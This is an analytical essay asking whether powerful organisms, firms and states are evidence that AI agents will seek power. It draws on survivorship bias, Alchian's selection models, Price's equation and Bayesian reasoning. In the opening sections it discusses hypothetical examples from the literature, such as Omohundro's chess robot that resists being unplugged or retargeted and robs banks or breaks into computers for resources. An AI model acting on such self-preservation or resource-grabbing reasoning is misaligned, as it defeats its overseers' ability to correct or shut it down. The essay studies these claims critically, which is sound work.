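# Survivorship and selection effects in citing powerful organisms, firms and states as evidence about AI

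## The argument from organisms, firms and states, and the objection from selection

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means, such as survival and resources, help with almost any final goal, so many different agents are likely to pursue them. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. Researchers who study AI risk use the thesis to predict that advanced AI agents will seek power, whatever their designers meant them to do. Power here means control over resources and over what others can do, a working definition broad enough to cover a forest tree, a bank and an empire.

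Defenders of the thesis argue for it mostly from first principles, but they also cite real-world examples. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) judged the conceptual case for power-seeking strong but the evidence then available from AI systems weak. Victoria Krakovna, an AI alignment researcher interviewed for the review, called instrumental convergence a very clear argument and added that "we can observe some of these effects in human systems and corporations".

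One objection to such cases is that organisms, firms and states that defended themselves badly have usually not survived for us to observe. We would therefore expect to see mostly ones that gather resources and protect themselves, even if none of them had ever worked out what resources are good for.

### The chess robot and its relatives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in a 2008 lecture, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He asked his audience to imagine a robot whose only goal is to play chess, and which always takes the action most likely to achieve that. Nobody has programmed it to protect itself, but it can't play chess if it is unplugged, so stopping people from unplugging it serves its goal better than letting them. It will also resist if its owners try to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.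 *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that money buys chess books and tutors, and that other people's computers can run chess searches, so the robot has reason to rob banks and break into machines. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that an agent will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. The drives arise because nearly every goal uses up physical resources (space, time, matter or energy), and an agent can always leave a surplus unused.

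In 2012 he extended the claim beyond machines to rational animals, and to people, companies and political movements "guided by simplistic goals". The qualifiers matter because nothing in the robot's goal counts against theft, whereas most people care about many other things. He also mentions insects that dodge predators expertly although their responses are entirely preprogrammed. This example fits poorly with the rest because the insect dodges as a result of descending from insects that dodged, whereas the robot protects itself through goal-directed reasoning, which means choosing an action because one expects it to bring about something one wants.

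Omohundro does explain how living things come to behave like the robot. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ever ending up better off by their own standards, and others can profit from the habit. Because rival species and rival traders gain by finding such irrationalities, natural selection and markets both push agents towards rational conduct. He adds that this pressure acts only on weaknesses that some competitor is already exploiting. A self-improving AI, he argues, would go further by inspecting itself and repairing weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

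This argument leads only to consistency, which does not by itself give an agent power. Someone who prefers Memphis to everywhere else and stays there can't be exploited through that preference, but gains no power by doing so. The step to consistency is also open to dispute. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is sceptical of the general idea that optimisation eliminates every agent whose choices expose it to sure losses.

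### Would help, and will pursue

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis the wording that later critics criticize. He writes that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

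Bostrom, a philosopher, is warier of living examples than Omohundro. He says we can expect any evolved creature to care about food, injury and offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Filing a tax return, for example, is a convergent goal for people in modern societies, but nobody has a drive to do it. He notes that people gather far more than they need, much of it for status, mates, friends and influence. He still expects a superintelligence with no social rivals to keep accumulating, but for different reasons, since it could put the extra resources into computation, backups and defences. He also gives a small counterexample from nature, the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there, and digests part of its own brain.

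The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits the instrumental convergence thesis into two claims and argues that the second does not follow from the first. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, across many goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Arguments that AI could end human control need a still stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It holds that agents would pursue such things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

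One can defend Goal Realization without empirical evidence. It follows more or less from what energy and money are that they help with most projects, and a survey of empires would add little. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, says that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". Goal Pursuit, by contrast, is a claim about how agents behave. Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim, and illustrates why with an AI that runs an electricity grid. It plans shrewdly, against its designers' wishes, to send electricity to one town and none to another, but never considers plans that would gain it power. Such a system is coherent, so we need evidence to learn whether real agents are like that, and organisms, firms and states are the agents with the longest record.

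Theory alone gives limited help here. Tarsney proves that power is in some sense a convergent goal for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value by their own standards. He also proves that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. The prediction that an agent will seek power is firmer when it has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which few organisms or firms have ever had.

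### Three effects that look alike

Carlsmith considers the obvious objection, pressed by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, among others, that humans may seek power, but only because of an evolutionary history that AI systems will not share. He answers that the argument infers an incentive to get power from the usefulness of power, not from human behavior. That is a fair answer, but anyone who gives it can no longer count the empires and corporations as support for Goal Pursuit.

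For those who want to count organisms, firms and states as evidence about AI, the word "selection" covers several distinct problems. Selection is a change in the make-up of a population that happens because some members last, grow or multiply more than others. The founders are all the members that started out, including those that later failed. A power-seeker is a member that acts to gain power, whatever causes it to do so.

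Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole population from the members that lasted. The usual example is a story about the statistician Abraham Wald. In the popular version, he tells American commanders in 1943 to armour the engines of their bombers, where the returning planes have few holes. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the best parts of the story. Wald's memoranda contain no advice about armour, though his colleague W. Allen Wallis later recalled that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. CNA, the research organisation that eventually published the memoranda, says analysts used Wald's method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

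What Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, actually did is more useful than the legend. He made up a mission of 400 planes, of which 359 return: 240 with no hits, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Suppose that enemy fire explains every loss, that no plane took more than four hits, and that a plane survives each hit with the same chance q, however many it has already taken. A plane with two hits then returns with probability q², so the number of planes that took two hits must be about 29/q². The same goes for the other rows, and since 160 planes took at least one hit,

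68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160,

which gives a q of about 0.85. The lost planes enter this equation only as a number, but without that number there is no equation.

To find which parts were vulnerable, Wald then assumed that bullets strike each part in proportion to its area, and compared this expected distribution with the locations of the 202 hits on the returning planes.

| Part | Share of the plane's surface | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
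|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 19% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Everything else | 23% | 27% | 2% |

Returning planes had twice as many holes in the fuselage as in the engines, and a hit to the fuselage was about an eighth as dangerous as a hit to the engines. This result depends heavily on the assumption about area, and Wald shows that something like it is unavoidable. If every hit on the returning planes were in one region, bullets might never strike the other region, or every strike there might be fatal, and the returning planes would fit both explanations equally well. Evidence about where bullets land has to come from elsewhere, for instance from the known spread of the guns or from firing dummy bullets at planes.

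The difficulty with the planes applies equally to states. If every state that survived a certain century sought power, perhaps all the original states did, or perhaps the others collapsed. To decide between these explanations, we need to know how many states there were at the start and roughly how they behaved then.

A separate distortion arises even among survivors, because writers who want to illustrate power-seeking choose powerful examples. They don't cite the corner bakery that has kept one oven for forty years, though it is still in business and easy to find. Carlsmith reports a version of this complaint from critics who note that plenty of people want food, shelter and safety and show little ambition beyond that. Choosing surviving firms at random would correct this distortion, whereas recovering the records of failed firms would not. Survivorship bias and the choice of examples both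 affect how common power-seeking looks without changing how common it is.

A separate effect of selection is to make the trait common. Suppose that 1,000 firms open in a town and that 100 of them hoard cash because of a founder's temperament or an accountant's habit. Sixty of the hoarders and 90 of the other 900 firms survive a crisis. Hoarders now make up 40% of the town's firms, up from 10%, although there are fewer hoarders than before and no firm has changed its behavior. It would be correct to report that 40% of the town's firms hoard cash, but a mistake to conclude that 40% of founders are inclined to hoard, or that the survivors hoard because they thought it through.

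This is filtering, meaning selection that only removes members and changes none of them. The economist Armen Alchian built a well-known model of surviving firms on a similar idea. The opposite of filtering is adaptation within a member, in which one organism, firm or state changes during its own existence through learning, imitation or planning. A bakery that starts saving after a bad winter has adapted, and it would count as a new power-seeker even if no other bakery had closed.

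### Four explanations for one pattern

Once the counting is right and power-seekers really are common among the survivors, there are at least four explanations to tell apart.

The survivors may seek power because they reason that it will serve their goals. For example, a minister might annex a province because she expects its mines to pay for what her government wants. Her state would then seek power even if no weaker neighbours had ever disappeared. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of reasoning, and if it explains why the survivors seek power, they would be good evidence for Goal Pursuit.

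Or filtering may have produced the whole pattern, as in the town with the crisis. Each member may have gathered resources on a whim, by following a rule or by accident, and the pattern across the population would not reflect anyone's plan.

A third possibility is that selection over earlier generations favoured an urge towards things that tended to bring power, and present members act on this inherited urge without considering its purpose. Such an urge can persist even when it harms the agent. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which Ackley and Littman evolved simulated agents in a world where trees offered shelter from predators. The agents became so attracted to trees that, past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave them. Humans may have inherited urges of this kind for status and safety. Firms and states have no genes, but a routine that each cohort teaches the next could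 play a similar role.

Finally, selection may have produced a capacity to reason, and that capacity may lead people to seek power. Ancestors who planned well left more descendants, and those descendants now work out for themselves that power is useful. Selection is part of the history, but the immediate cause of the conduct is goal-directed reasoning. Carlsmith notes that few people devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, while most would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque. One would expect reasoners to respond in this way to how much a goal demands of them, and an agent in the grip of a fixed urge, like the starving tree-dwellers, to do so less. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since an inherited appetite for wealth together with ordinary laziness might produce the same behaviour.

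These explanations have different implications for AI. If survivors seek power because they reason, however they gained that ability, then an AI system that reasons about its goals might well seek power too, even without a history of selection. If filtering or an inherited drive is responsible, the survivors are evidence about AI only to the extent that AI systems have been selected in a comparable way. The obvious candidate for such selection is reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it receives a higher reward.

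Behaviour produced by such training raises the same question of cause. Carlsmith describes how OpenAI rewarded one team of simulated agents for staying hidden and another for finding them, with no reward for touching the blocks and ramps. The hiders learned to take the ramps and lock them away before the seekers could reach them. Carlsmith grants that it is unclear how much planning to attribute to these agents.

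## Models in which survival needs no foresight

Economists in the 1940s were already debating how much planning to read into successful behaviour, because interviews with businessmen did not match the textbooks. Robert Hall and Charles Hitch had reported in 1939 that firms set prices by a rule of thumb based on their full costs, without weighing the cost of one more unit against the revenue it would bring. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois 2008) describes the quarrel that followed, in which one side held that the textbook theory was wrong and the other that businessmen did follow it. The economist Armen Alchian thought both positions irrelevant. He also worked for the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, and had found there that a standard formula for the labour needed to build planes was off by an average of 25% over a run of 1,000 planes. With forecasts that poor, people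 could seldom know in advance which plan would earn the most.

### Positive profits and random roads

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argues that firms cannot follow the instruction "maximise profits" under uncertainty, because every action open to them has a spread of possible outcomes and the spreads for different actions overlap. To survive in a market, a firm only has to take in more than it spends, whether through reasoning or luck, while firms that make losses disappear. Success also depends on performance relative to competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf.

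Alchian then removes foresight altogether. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Someone who knows which road that is can predict that all the moving cars will soon be on it. We might call their drivers wise, although they were only lucky. If the petrol then moves to another road, the drivers stranded there can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although no driver has changed route.

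The same thing can happen to firms. Suppose wages rise and every businessman truthfully tells an interviewer that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour relative to their capital now have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm will soon use less labour. An economist who predicted this fall by assuming that firms cut costs would also be right.

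Alchian's argument is limited because selection can only pick from what somebody has tried. If no traveller takes the road with petrol, soon nobody is moving. He therefore makes the frequency of any conduct depend on how often it appears as well as on how well it survives. He also does not deny that people plan, and claims only that foresight is sufficient but not necessary for the result. When planners disagree about an uncertain future, their actions as a group may look just like random choice.

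### A million pairs of coin-tossers

Alchian argues that luck could explain even a firm's hundred profitable years, using an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is level with the other player.

Half of the pairs stop after two tosses, because the second toss cancels the first half the time. After four tosses 3/8 of the pairs have never been level. In general, the share of pairs that have not been level at any point in the first 2m tosses is the number of ways to get m heads in 2m tosses, divided by 2 to the power 2m. For large m this is very close to

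1/√(πm).

Ten years of play come to about 105 million tosses, so m is about 52.6 million. The share of pairs still playing is then about 1 in 12,850, or 78 of the million pairs. If the players' heirs continue the games, about 8 pairs are still playing after a thousand years. Alchian's figures, "a hundred-odd pairs" and a dozen or so, are a little high but of the right order of magnitude.

The survivors would also look talented, though their large leads and staying power come only from chance. Suppose each toss is for one franc. Because the game is fair, the average lead over all million pairs, counting finished pairs as zero, stays at the one franc won on the first toss. The 78 pairs left after ten years therefore hold the entire million francs of lead, an average of nearly 13,000 francs each. Older pairs are also more likely to keep going. A pair that has lasted ten years has a 71% chance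 of lasting another ten, whereas a new pair has only a 50% chance of surviving its second toss.

Alchian concludes that we can't infer anything from a firm's long life until we know how many firms started, how large and risky each bet was, and how often the firm made one. Wald's equation for the bombers also required the starting number. Alchian adds that there may even be fewer long-lived firms than pure luck would produce, but only records of openings and closures could settle this.

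*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (Barnett and Levinthal, 2017) describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's performance is its skill plus a random part. In this model, if good luck tends to persist from one period to the next and extreme luck is fairly common, then over time the very best results come mostly from luck, and selection ends up working against the most skilled firms.

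### What has to carry over

In 1953, Milton Friedman turned Alchian's argument into a much stronger claim. He held that a firm prospers whenever its conduct happens to match what a well-informed profit-maximiser would do, and otherwise loses resources, so economists may treat firms as if they maximised profits. Sidney Winter tested this claim with simple models of an industry in his 1964 dissertation. Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that Friedman's conclusion was sensitive to several assumptions that Friedman had not mentioned.

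The most basic condition is that success must carry over. Winter wrote that without a causal link between one generation's characteristics and the next there could be "no natural selection and no evolution", a passage Tokumaru quotes while tracing the debate in *Innovation and Organization*. Imagine 1,024 firms that each draw a new price at random every year, and suppose that half of the possible prices ruin a firm. After ten years about one firm is left, and despite its perfect record it has a 50% chance of closing the next year. If every firm had instead kept its first price, 512 would have survived the first year and all of them would still be in business. Scarce petrol can sort Alchian's travellers because they stay on their roads, whereas Borel's players carry forward only their scores.

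Biologists impose a similar requirement. Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) reviews the standard formulations, including a textbook version that begins with the condition that entities reproduce to form a new generation. Filtering can happen without reproduction, but only if members' traits last long enough for the filter to act on them.

According to Winter, a firm's rules last, but the market responds only to its actions. Suppose that one bakery works out its best price every week, that another always adds 20% to its costs, and that under present conditions both charge the same. Both survive until costs or demand change by enough, and for long enough, to ruin the second. The same goes for a firm that buys suppliers after careful thought about its future and one that buys any that come up for sale. Their survival shows that buying suppliers paid off in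 the conditions they have met so far, but it is little evidence of which rule either firm follows or what either would do in new conditions.

Firms can also copy each other's rules without knowing the reasons for them. Alchian thought that managers who can't calculate the best action copy whatever successful firms have in common, and he saw conventional markups and accounting ratios as imitation written down as rules. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, explain that a habit passes from one person to another when the second copies the first's action and repeats it until it becomes a habit too. The two need to share only the behaviour, and their thoughts may be quite different. An industry could therefore be full of firms that build up cash reserves when only one founder had ever thought about why.

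### Reasoning well and going bankrupt

In the models so far, good reasoners are just hard to pick out, but in others they do worse than the rest. The clearest case concerns how many resources a firm should keep.

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, model a firm whose earnings vary randomly around an average. The owner decides how much to pay out, and the firm fails if its capital falls to zero. Maximising profit means maximising the expected total of payouts, with later ones counting for less. Extra capital brings in less and less, so beyond a certain level a dollar is worth more to the owner paid out than kept. The best policy is to pay out nothing below that level and any capital above it. Because capital then never rises past it, a long enough run of losses can always wipe the firm out, and the firm almost certainly fails eventually.

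Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $3 million, and its owners discount the future at 5% a year. The best ceiling is about $12 million. A firm that starts with that much and follows the policy lasts about 48 years on average and is certain to fail eventually. An identical firm that instead pays out $0.9 million every year, whatever it earns, and keeps the rest has a 23% chance of never failing.

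Investors ought to prefer the first firm, since its expected payouts are worth $20 million today against $13.6 million for the rival's. But $13.6 million is still more than the $12 million the rival started with, so somebody may well fund it. Dutta and Radner prove that some firms like the rival will find backers if the firms seeking money are varied enough and the going rate of return is below the best a firm could offer. After a long time, practically all the surviving firms will be ones that did not maximise profits, even if new firms keep arriving.

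The owner who reasons best about the goal stops accumulating at $12 million, while the rivals that last forever are those whose capital keeps growing. Anyone who looked at this industry after a few centuries would see large firms that hoard money, and might well conclude, wrongly, that hoarding served their owners' goals best. The maximiser does protect itself, and when its capital is nearly gone it behaves as if survival were all that mattered. But it will pay only so much to survive, and over a long enough period any such limit leads to failure.

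The result depends on the owner's goal and on the model's assumptions. An owner who cared only about the firm's survival would keep more capital, and Dutta and Radner acknowledge that takeovers might change their findings. They also assume that returns to capital diminish, because otherwise the largest possible profit would be either zero or infinite.

When firms are big enough to affect one another, selection can favour another departure from profit maximisation. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that a firm may be more likely to survive if it gives up some profit to hurt its profit-maximising competitors more than itself, which he calls "spiteful" behaviour. This can work because survival, as in Alchian's race, depends on staying ahead of competitors, and a firm can do that by slowing them down. Such spite gives a firm power in the sense of control over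 what others can do, but leaves it with less money than it could have had.

### When markets favour the trader who is right

In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), Lawrence Blume and David Easley look for conditions under which Friedman's argument holds. They first suppose that firms can grow only by reinvesting their earnings and that earnings involve no chance. If owners are equally patient and some technical conditions hold, firms that make the most of their funds drive out those that consistently earn less on theirs, as Friedman argued. But as some firms grow, prices and the ranking of firms by profitability change, so output can cycle and never reach an efficient level. Once outsiders can invest, less profitable firms are no longer sure to be driven out, because investors with mistaken expectations may grow richer and keep badly run firms alive with their money.

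The fate of the firms then depends on the fate of the investors. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reports that traders with correct beliefs win when all traders are equally patient and markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible event.

To see why correct beliefs win, suppose that two traders with equal wealth bet repeatedly on a fair coin. Ann gives heads a 50% chance and Bob gives it 60%. Each period, both reinvest the same share of their wealth, splitting it between claims that pay on heads and claims that pay on tails in proportion to the chances they assign. Bob's wealth relative to Ann's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 after heads and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after tails, so one of each multiplies it by 0.96. After 50 heads and 50 tails he has 13% as much as Ann, and his relative wealth tends to keep falling as they continue to bet.

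If Ann reinvests 95% of her wealth each period and Bob reinvests 98%, the difference multiplies Bob's wealth relative to Ann's by 1.03 a period, which is just enough to outweigh his mistake. After the same 100 tosses he has nearly three times as much as Ann, though he is still wrong about the coin. Ann has made no error, because she likes to spend and 95% may be the right amount to save given what she wants.

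When markets are incomplete, a trader with correct beliefs can be driven out even if all traders are equally patient. If other traders are too optimistic about an asset, its price may rise so far that she does best to spend more now and save less, which eventually removes her from the market. Blume and Easley conclude that selection favours the rule under which a trader's share of total wealth grows fastest. They also proved in 1992 that if only one trader uses the best such rule, that trader ends up with all the wealth in the economy. The trader need not want this outcome or know that the rule leads to it.

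### One equation for sorting and changing

These models differ in how the population changes. In some of them members drop out or grow at different rates, and in others, such as Alchian's account of imitation, members alter their own conduct. George Price, an American who took up population genetics in London, published an equation in 1970 that separates the two. Give each member a trait value z and let w be the number of successors it leaves, counting a member that simply lasts as its own single successor and one that disappears as having none. Write w̄ for the average of w, and Δz for the difference between a member's trait and the average trait of its successors. Then

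change in the average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄.

The first term is the covariance between the trait and success, and it is positive when members with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term is the average change between members and their successors, weighted by how many successors each member leaves. It includes the effects of learning, imitation and faulty copying. Neither term refers to genes, and Fernando and colleagues (2012) point out in a review of theories about selection within the brain that Price deliberately did not tie his formulation to biology.

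In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, 50 never buy up their rivals (trait 0) and 50 do so whenever they can (trait 1), so the average trait value is 0.5. Each of the following histories raises that average to 0.75.

| What happens | First term | Second term | Population afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm with trait 1 leaves three successors, each with trait 0 leaves one | 0.25 | 0 | 50 at 0, 150 at 1 |
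| Every firm gains 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 50 at 0.25, 50 at 1.25 |
| Half of the firms at 0 copy the others | 0 | 0.25 | 25 at 0, 75 at 1 |

In the top row, dividing the covariance of 0.5 by a w̄ of 2 gives 0.25. The average alone can't distinguish the three histories. A full list of trait values would identify the middle one, but the other two both end with a quarter of the firms at 0 and three quarters at 1. Only a record that follows individual firms, or links them to their successors, can show whether selection or imitation produced the change.

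The example of the hoarding firms in the town with the crisis involves only the first term, because no firm there changed its habits. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, use Price's definition to distinguish "subset selection", which only narrows an existing population, from "generative selection", which also adds new members. Filtering corresponds to subset selection.

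Price's equation is an exact identity, so it holds whatever caused the numbers that go into it. If firms with rich founders tend both to hoard cash and to survive, the first term will be positive even if hoarding does nothing for survival. Neither term measures foresight. Firms that bought up their rivals from the beginning appear in the first term even if they thought hard about it, and firms that copied them appear in the second even if they didn't think at all. The equation can show that a population became more power-seeking through sorting, but to learn why some members sought power to begin with, we have to look at the members themselves.

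### What sorting explains about a member

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober uses a classroom example to show that selection can explain why every member of a group has a trait without explaining why any particular member has it. Suppose a school admits children to a room only if they can read at third-grade level. The admission test explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not why any particular child does, because a child who passed would read just as well if the school had never set a test. That child's reading level has to be explained by things like lessons and parents.

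Sober's point also limits the objection from selection, because filtering doesn't show that the survivors act without reasons. The town's crisis explains why so many of the remaining firms hoard cash, but the founder of any one of them may still have reasoned as Omohundro's chess robot would.

The biologist Richard Lewontin drew a related distinction between theories of change. Levins and Lewontin (1985), in *Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, call a theory "transformational" if the population changes because its members do, each passing through a series of stages. The average height of a school class rises over a year in this way, because every child grows. Lewontin called Darwin's theory "variational". In such a theory the members differ from one another, and the population changes because some leave more successors than others, even if no member changes during its life.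 On the variational view, a population of ruthless states could come from a mixed one without any state becoming more ruthless.

From 1988 onwards, the philosopher Karen Neander objected that Sober's classroom leaves out the cumulative effects of selection. The school tests the children only once, whereas in nature the survivors reproduce and the next new variation arises among their offspring. Suppose that a useful organ requires change A and then change B, and that B appears in one birth out of 10,000 but only works in an animal that already has A. If 100 animals out of 100,000 are born with A in each generation, the chance that a working B appears in a given generation is about 1%. Once selection has spread A to the whole population, about ten working Bs appear per generation. Selection did not produce these mutations, but without it the combination would probably have taken much longer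 to arise. So selection is part of the reason that animals with the organ exist, and on Neander's view it helps to explain why each of them has it.

Sober defended his position in 1995. His defenders often add that an animal could not have had different parents, so selection determines which animals come into existence but never gives a particular animal a trait it would otherwise have lacked. For the question of why survivors seek power, Neander's point holds either way. An inherited urge for status, or a brain that can plan a conquest, has too many parts to have arisen complete by chance in a single founder, so any account of how today's members came to have it should include the history of selection.

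Her argument requires descent or copying over many rounds, so it applies to animals, and perhaps to firms whose managers copy the survivors' routines and then add to them. It doesn't apply to Borel's coin-tossers, however long they play.

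## How much a list of powerful survivors can prove

Alchian's warning that we can infer nothing from a firm's long life until we know how many firms started applies equally to a firm's power. Suppose that a share p of the founders in some population are power-seekers, that each of these becomes powerful with probability a, and that each of the other founders becomes powerful with probability b. The share of power-seekers among the powerful is then

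pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

A list of powerful organisms, firms or states can show, at best, the value of this whole fraction, but the claim that agents tend to seek power whatever their goals is about p.

Suppose that 10% of 100,000 founders seek power (p), and that 1% of the power-seekers (a) and 0.01% of the others (b) become powerful. Then 100 of the 10,000 power-seekers become powerful, and so do 9 of the 90,000 others. Power-seekers make up 92% of the 109 powerful founders, although 90% of all founders never sought power.

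The other 9,900 power-seekers may all have failed, while 5% of the remaining founders kept going in a small way, like the bakery with one oven. The list would still be 92% power-seekers, because none of these founders are on it. But power-seekers would be only about 2% of all survivors, and a founder who only wanted to stay in business would have been about five times as likely to do so without seeking power.

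### Nine founders in ten, or one in ten

We can measure how much such a list should change anyone's mind by comparing the hypothesis that p is 90% with the hypothesis that it is 10%, keeping a and b as before. The strength of an observation as evidence for one hypothesis over another is its probability under the first divided by its probability under the second.

A randomly chosen founder is 9 times as likely to be a power-seeker if 90% of founders are power-seekers as it is if 10% are. For a random pick from the powerful, the probabilities under the same two hypotheses are 99.9% and 91.7%, a ratio of only 1.09. A reader who began by thinking the hypotheses equally likely should give the higher one a 52% chance after seeing one powerful power-seeker, compared with 90% after seeing one randomly chosen founder that is a power-seeker. Ten powerful power-seekers give a combined ratio of about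 2.3, which raises that chance to 70%. It would take 26 of them to match the one founder, and they would have to be independent cases, since ten firms that all copied the same ambitious rival provide little more evidence than one.

A powerful member that never sought power is much stronger evidence. The chance that a powerful member is such an exception is 8.3% if p is 10% and 0.11% if p is 90%, so finding one favours the lower value of p by a factor of 74. It would take about 51 powerful power-seekers to cancel this out. But a writer looking for illustrations of power-seeking has no reason to mention an exception.

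These results depend on a and b only through their ratio, which measures how much more often power comes to those who seek it.

| a divided by b | Power-seekers among the powerful if p = 10% | The same if p = 90% | Factor from one powerful power-seeker | Factor from ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 9 | 3.5 billion |
| 10 | 53% | 98.9% | 1.88 | about 550 |
| 100 | 92% | 99.9% | 1.09 | 2.3 |
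| 1,000 | 99.1% | 99.99% | 1.009 | 1.09 |
| b is zero | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

If founders who seek power and founders who don't are equally likely to gain it, perhaps because power depends on whose land has oil under it, a list of the powerful is as good as a random sample. The list can be even better evidence than a random sample if neighbours join forces against ambitious states. Suppose this makes unambitious states ten times as likely to gain power. Finding that a powerful state was ambitious would then favour the 90% hypothesis by a factor of 43, because few powerful states would be ambitious unless ambition were very common. If nobody gains power without seeking it, the list is no evidence of how common power-seeking is.

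Even a complete and honest list doesn't determine p, the share of founders who seek power. Among the powerful, there are 100 power-seekers for every 9 others, or about 11 to 1. This is the ratio among founders (1 to 9) multiplied by a/b, the advantage of seeking power (100). We would also get about 11 to 1 if half the founders sought power and a/b were 11, or if 92% of them did and seeking power made no difference. This is a problem for anyone who cites powerful survivors to show both that seeking power helps agents become powerful and that most agents seek it, because the more of the pattern we attribute to that advantage, the less is left to explain by a large number of power-seekers at the start.

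### A net that catches only large fish

Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, discusses an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington that corresponds to the last row of the table. Someone nets a large fish in a pond and takes this as evidence that most of the fish there are large. Then they notice that the net's holes are too big to hold small fish. They would have caught a large fish whatever the pond was like, so the catch is no evidence about the others.

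The table applies only if the writer picks powerful members without regard to how they behaved. A writer who picks examples because they illustrate power-seeking will get a list of power-seekers whatever the true values of a and b. If the writer passes over every powerful member that wasn't ambitious, the list doesn't provide even the factor of 1.09.

Survivors can sometimes be evidence. The philosopher Kotzen describes a prisoner who is still alive after facing a firing squad. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but his survival is still evidence that the soldiers meant to miss, since he was more likely to survive if they did. Eddington's net brings up one fish per throw whatever is in the pond, but the number of powerful members may well depend on p. Out of 100,000 founders, we should expect 901 to become powerful if p is 90%, and only 109 if p is 10%. Anyone who knew the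 number of founders and the values of a and b could therefore learn a lot about p by counting the powerful, without asking how any of them behaved. This doesn't work when only a limited number can become powerful. A market that can hold only one dominant firm will tend to have one whether its founders were mostly ambitious or mostly not.

### Whether seeking power pays

The list does show that agents who seek power can get it, since a is not zero if 100 power-seekers became powerful. This somewhat supports Thorstad's Goal Realization, but not Goal Pursuit, which depends on how many agents seek power. In the worked case, seeking power makes a founder 100 times as likely to get it, and 90% of founders still don't try. On those figures, many of them are right not to, since most goals also require the founder to stay in business.

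A list of powerful survivors can't by itself show that seeking power works better than not seeking it. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) uses Bayes' theorem to show that a trait improves the chance of success exactly when it is more common among the successful than in the whole population. If 92% of the powerful are power-seekers, then seeking power improved the founders' chances only if fewer than 92% of them sought it, so we need to know that share from some other source. Lifchits and colleagues note that hand-picked examples show only that some successes have the trait, not how common it is among them.

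Political scientists have often left out this comparison. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, examined the theory that governments help poor countries grow by controlling workers. The theory's supporters had mostly studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew quickly while their governments restrained labour. Geddes scored developing countries from 1, where unions were free and strikes fairly common, to 4, where unions were illegal or fully state-controlled, or violence against workers was very severe. She compared these scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Her sample included slow-growing countries as well as fast-growing ones. It excluded only Communist countries, which the theory did not cover, and countries whose growth had other obvious influences, such as rich oil exporters and those with long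 civil wars.

Across this wider sample the scores accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth, and countries with higher scores tended to grow slightly more slowly. Governments in slow-growing countries restrained labour just as often. In East Asia alone the scores accounted for 56%, and specialists on the region had generalised from East Asia to the whole Third World. But East Asian countries grew by an average of 5.2% a year in this period and African ones by 1.0%, so choosing cases by region came close to choosing them by growth. Geddes acknowledges that a comparison of only two variables can't refute the theory, because other differences between countries might hide a real effect.

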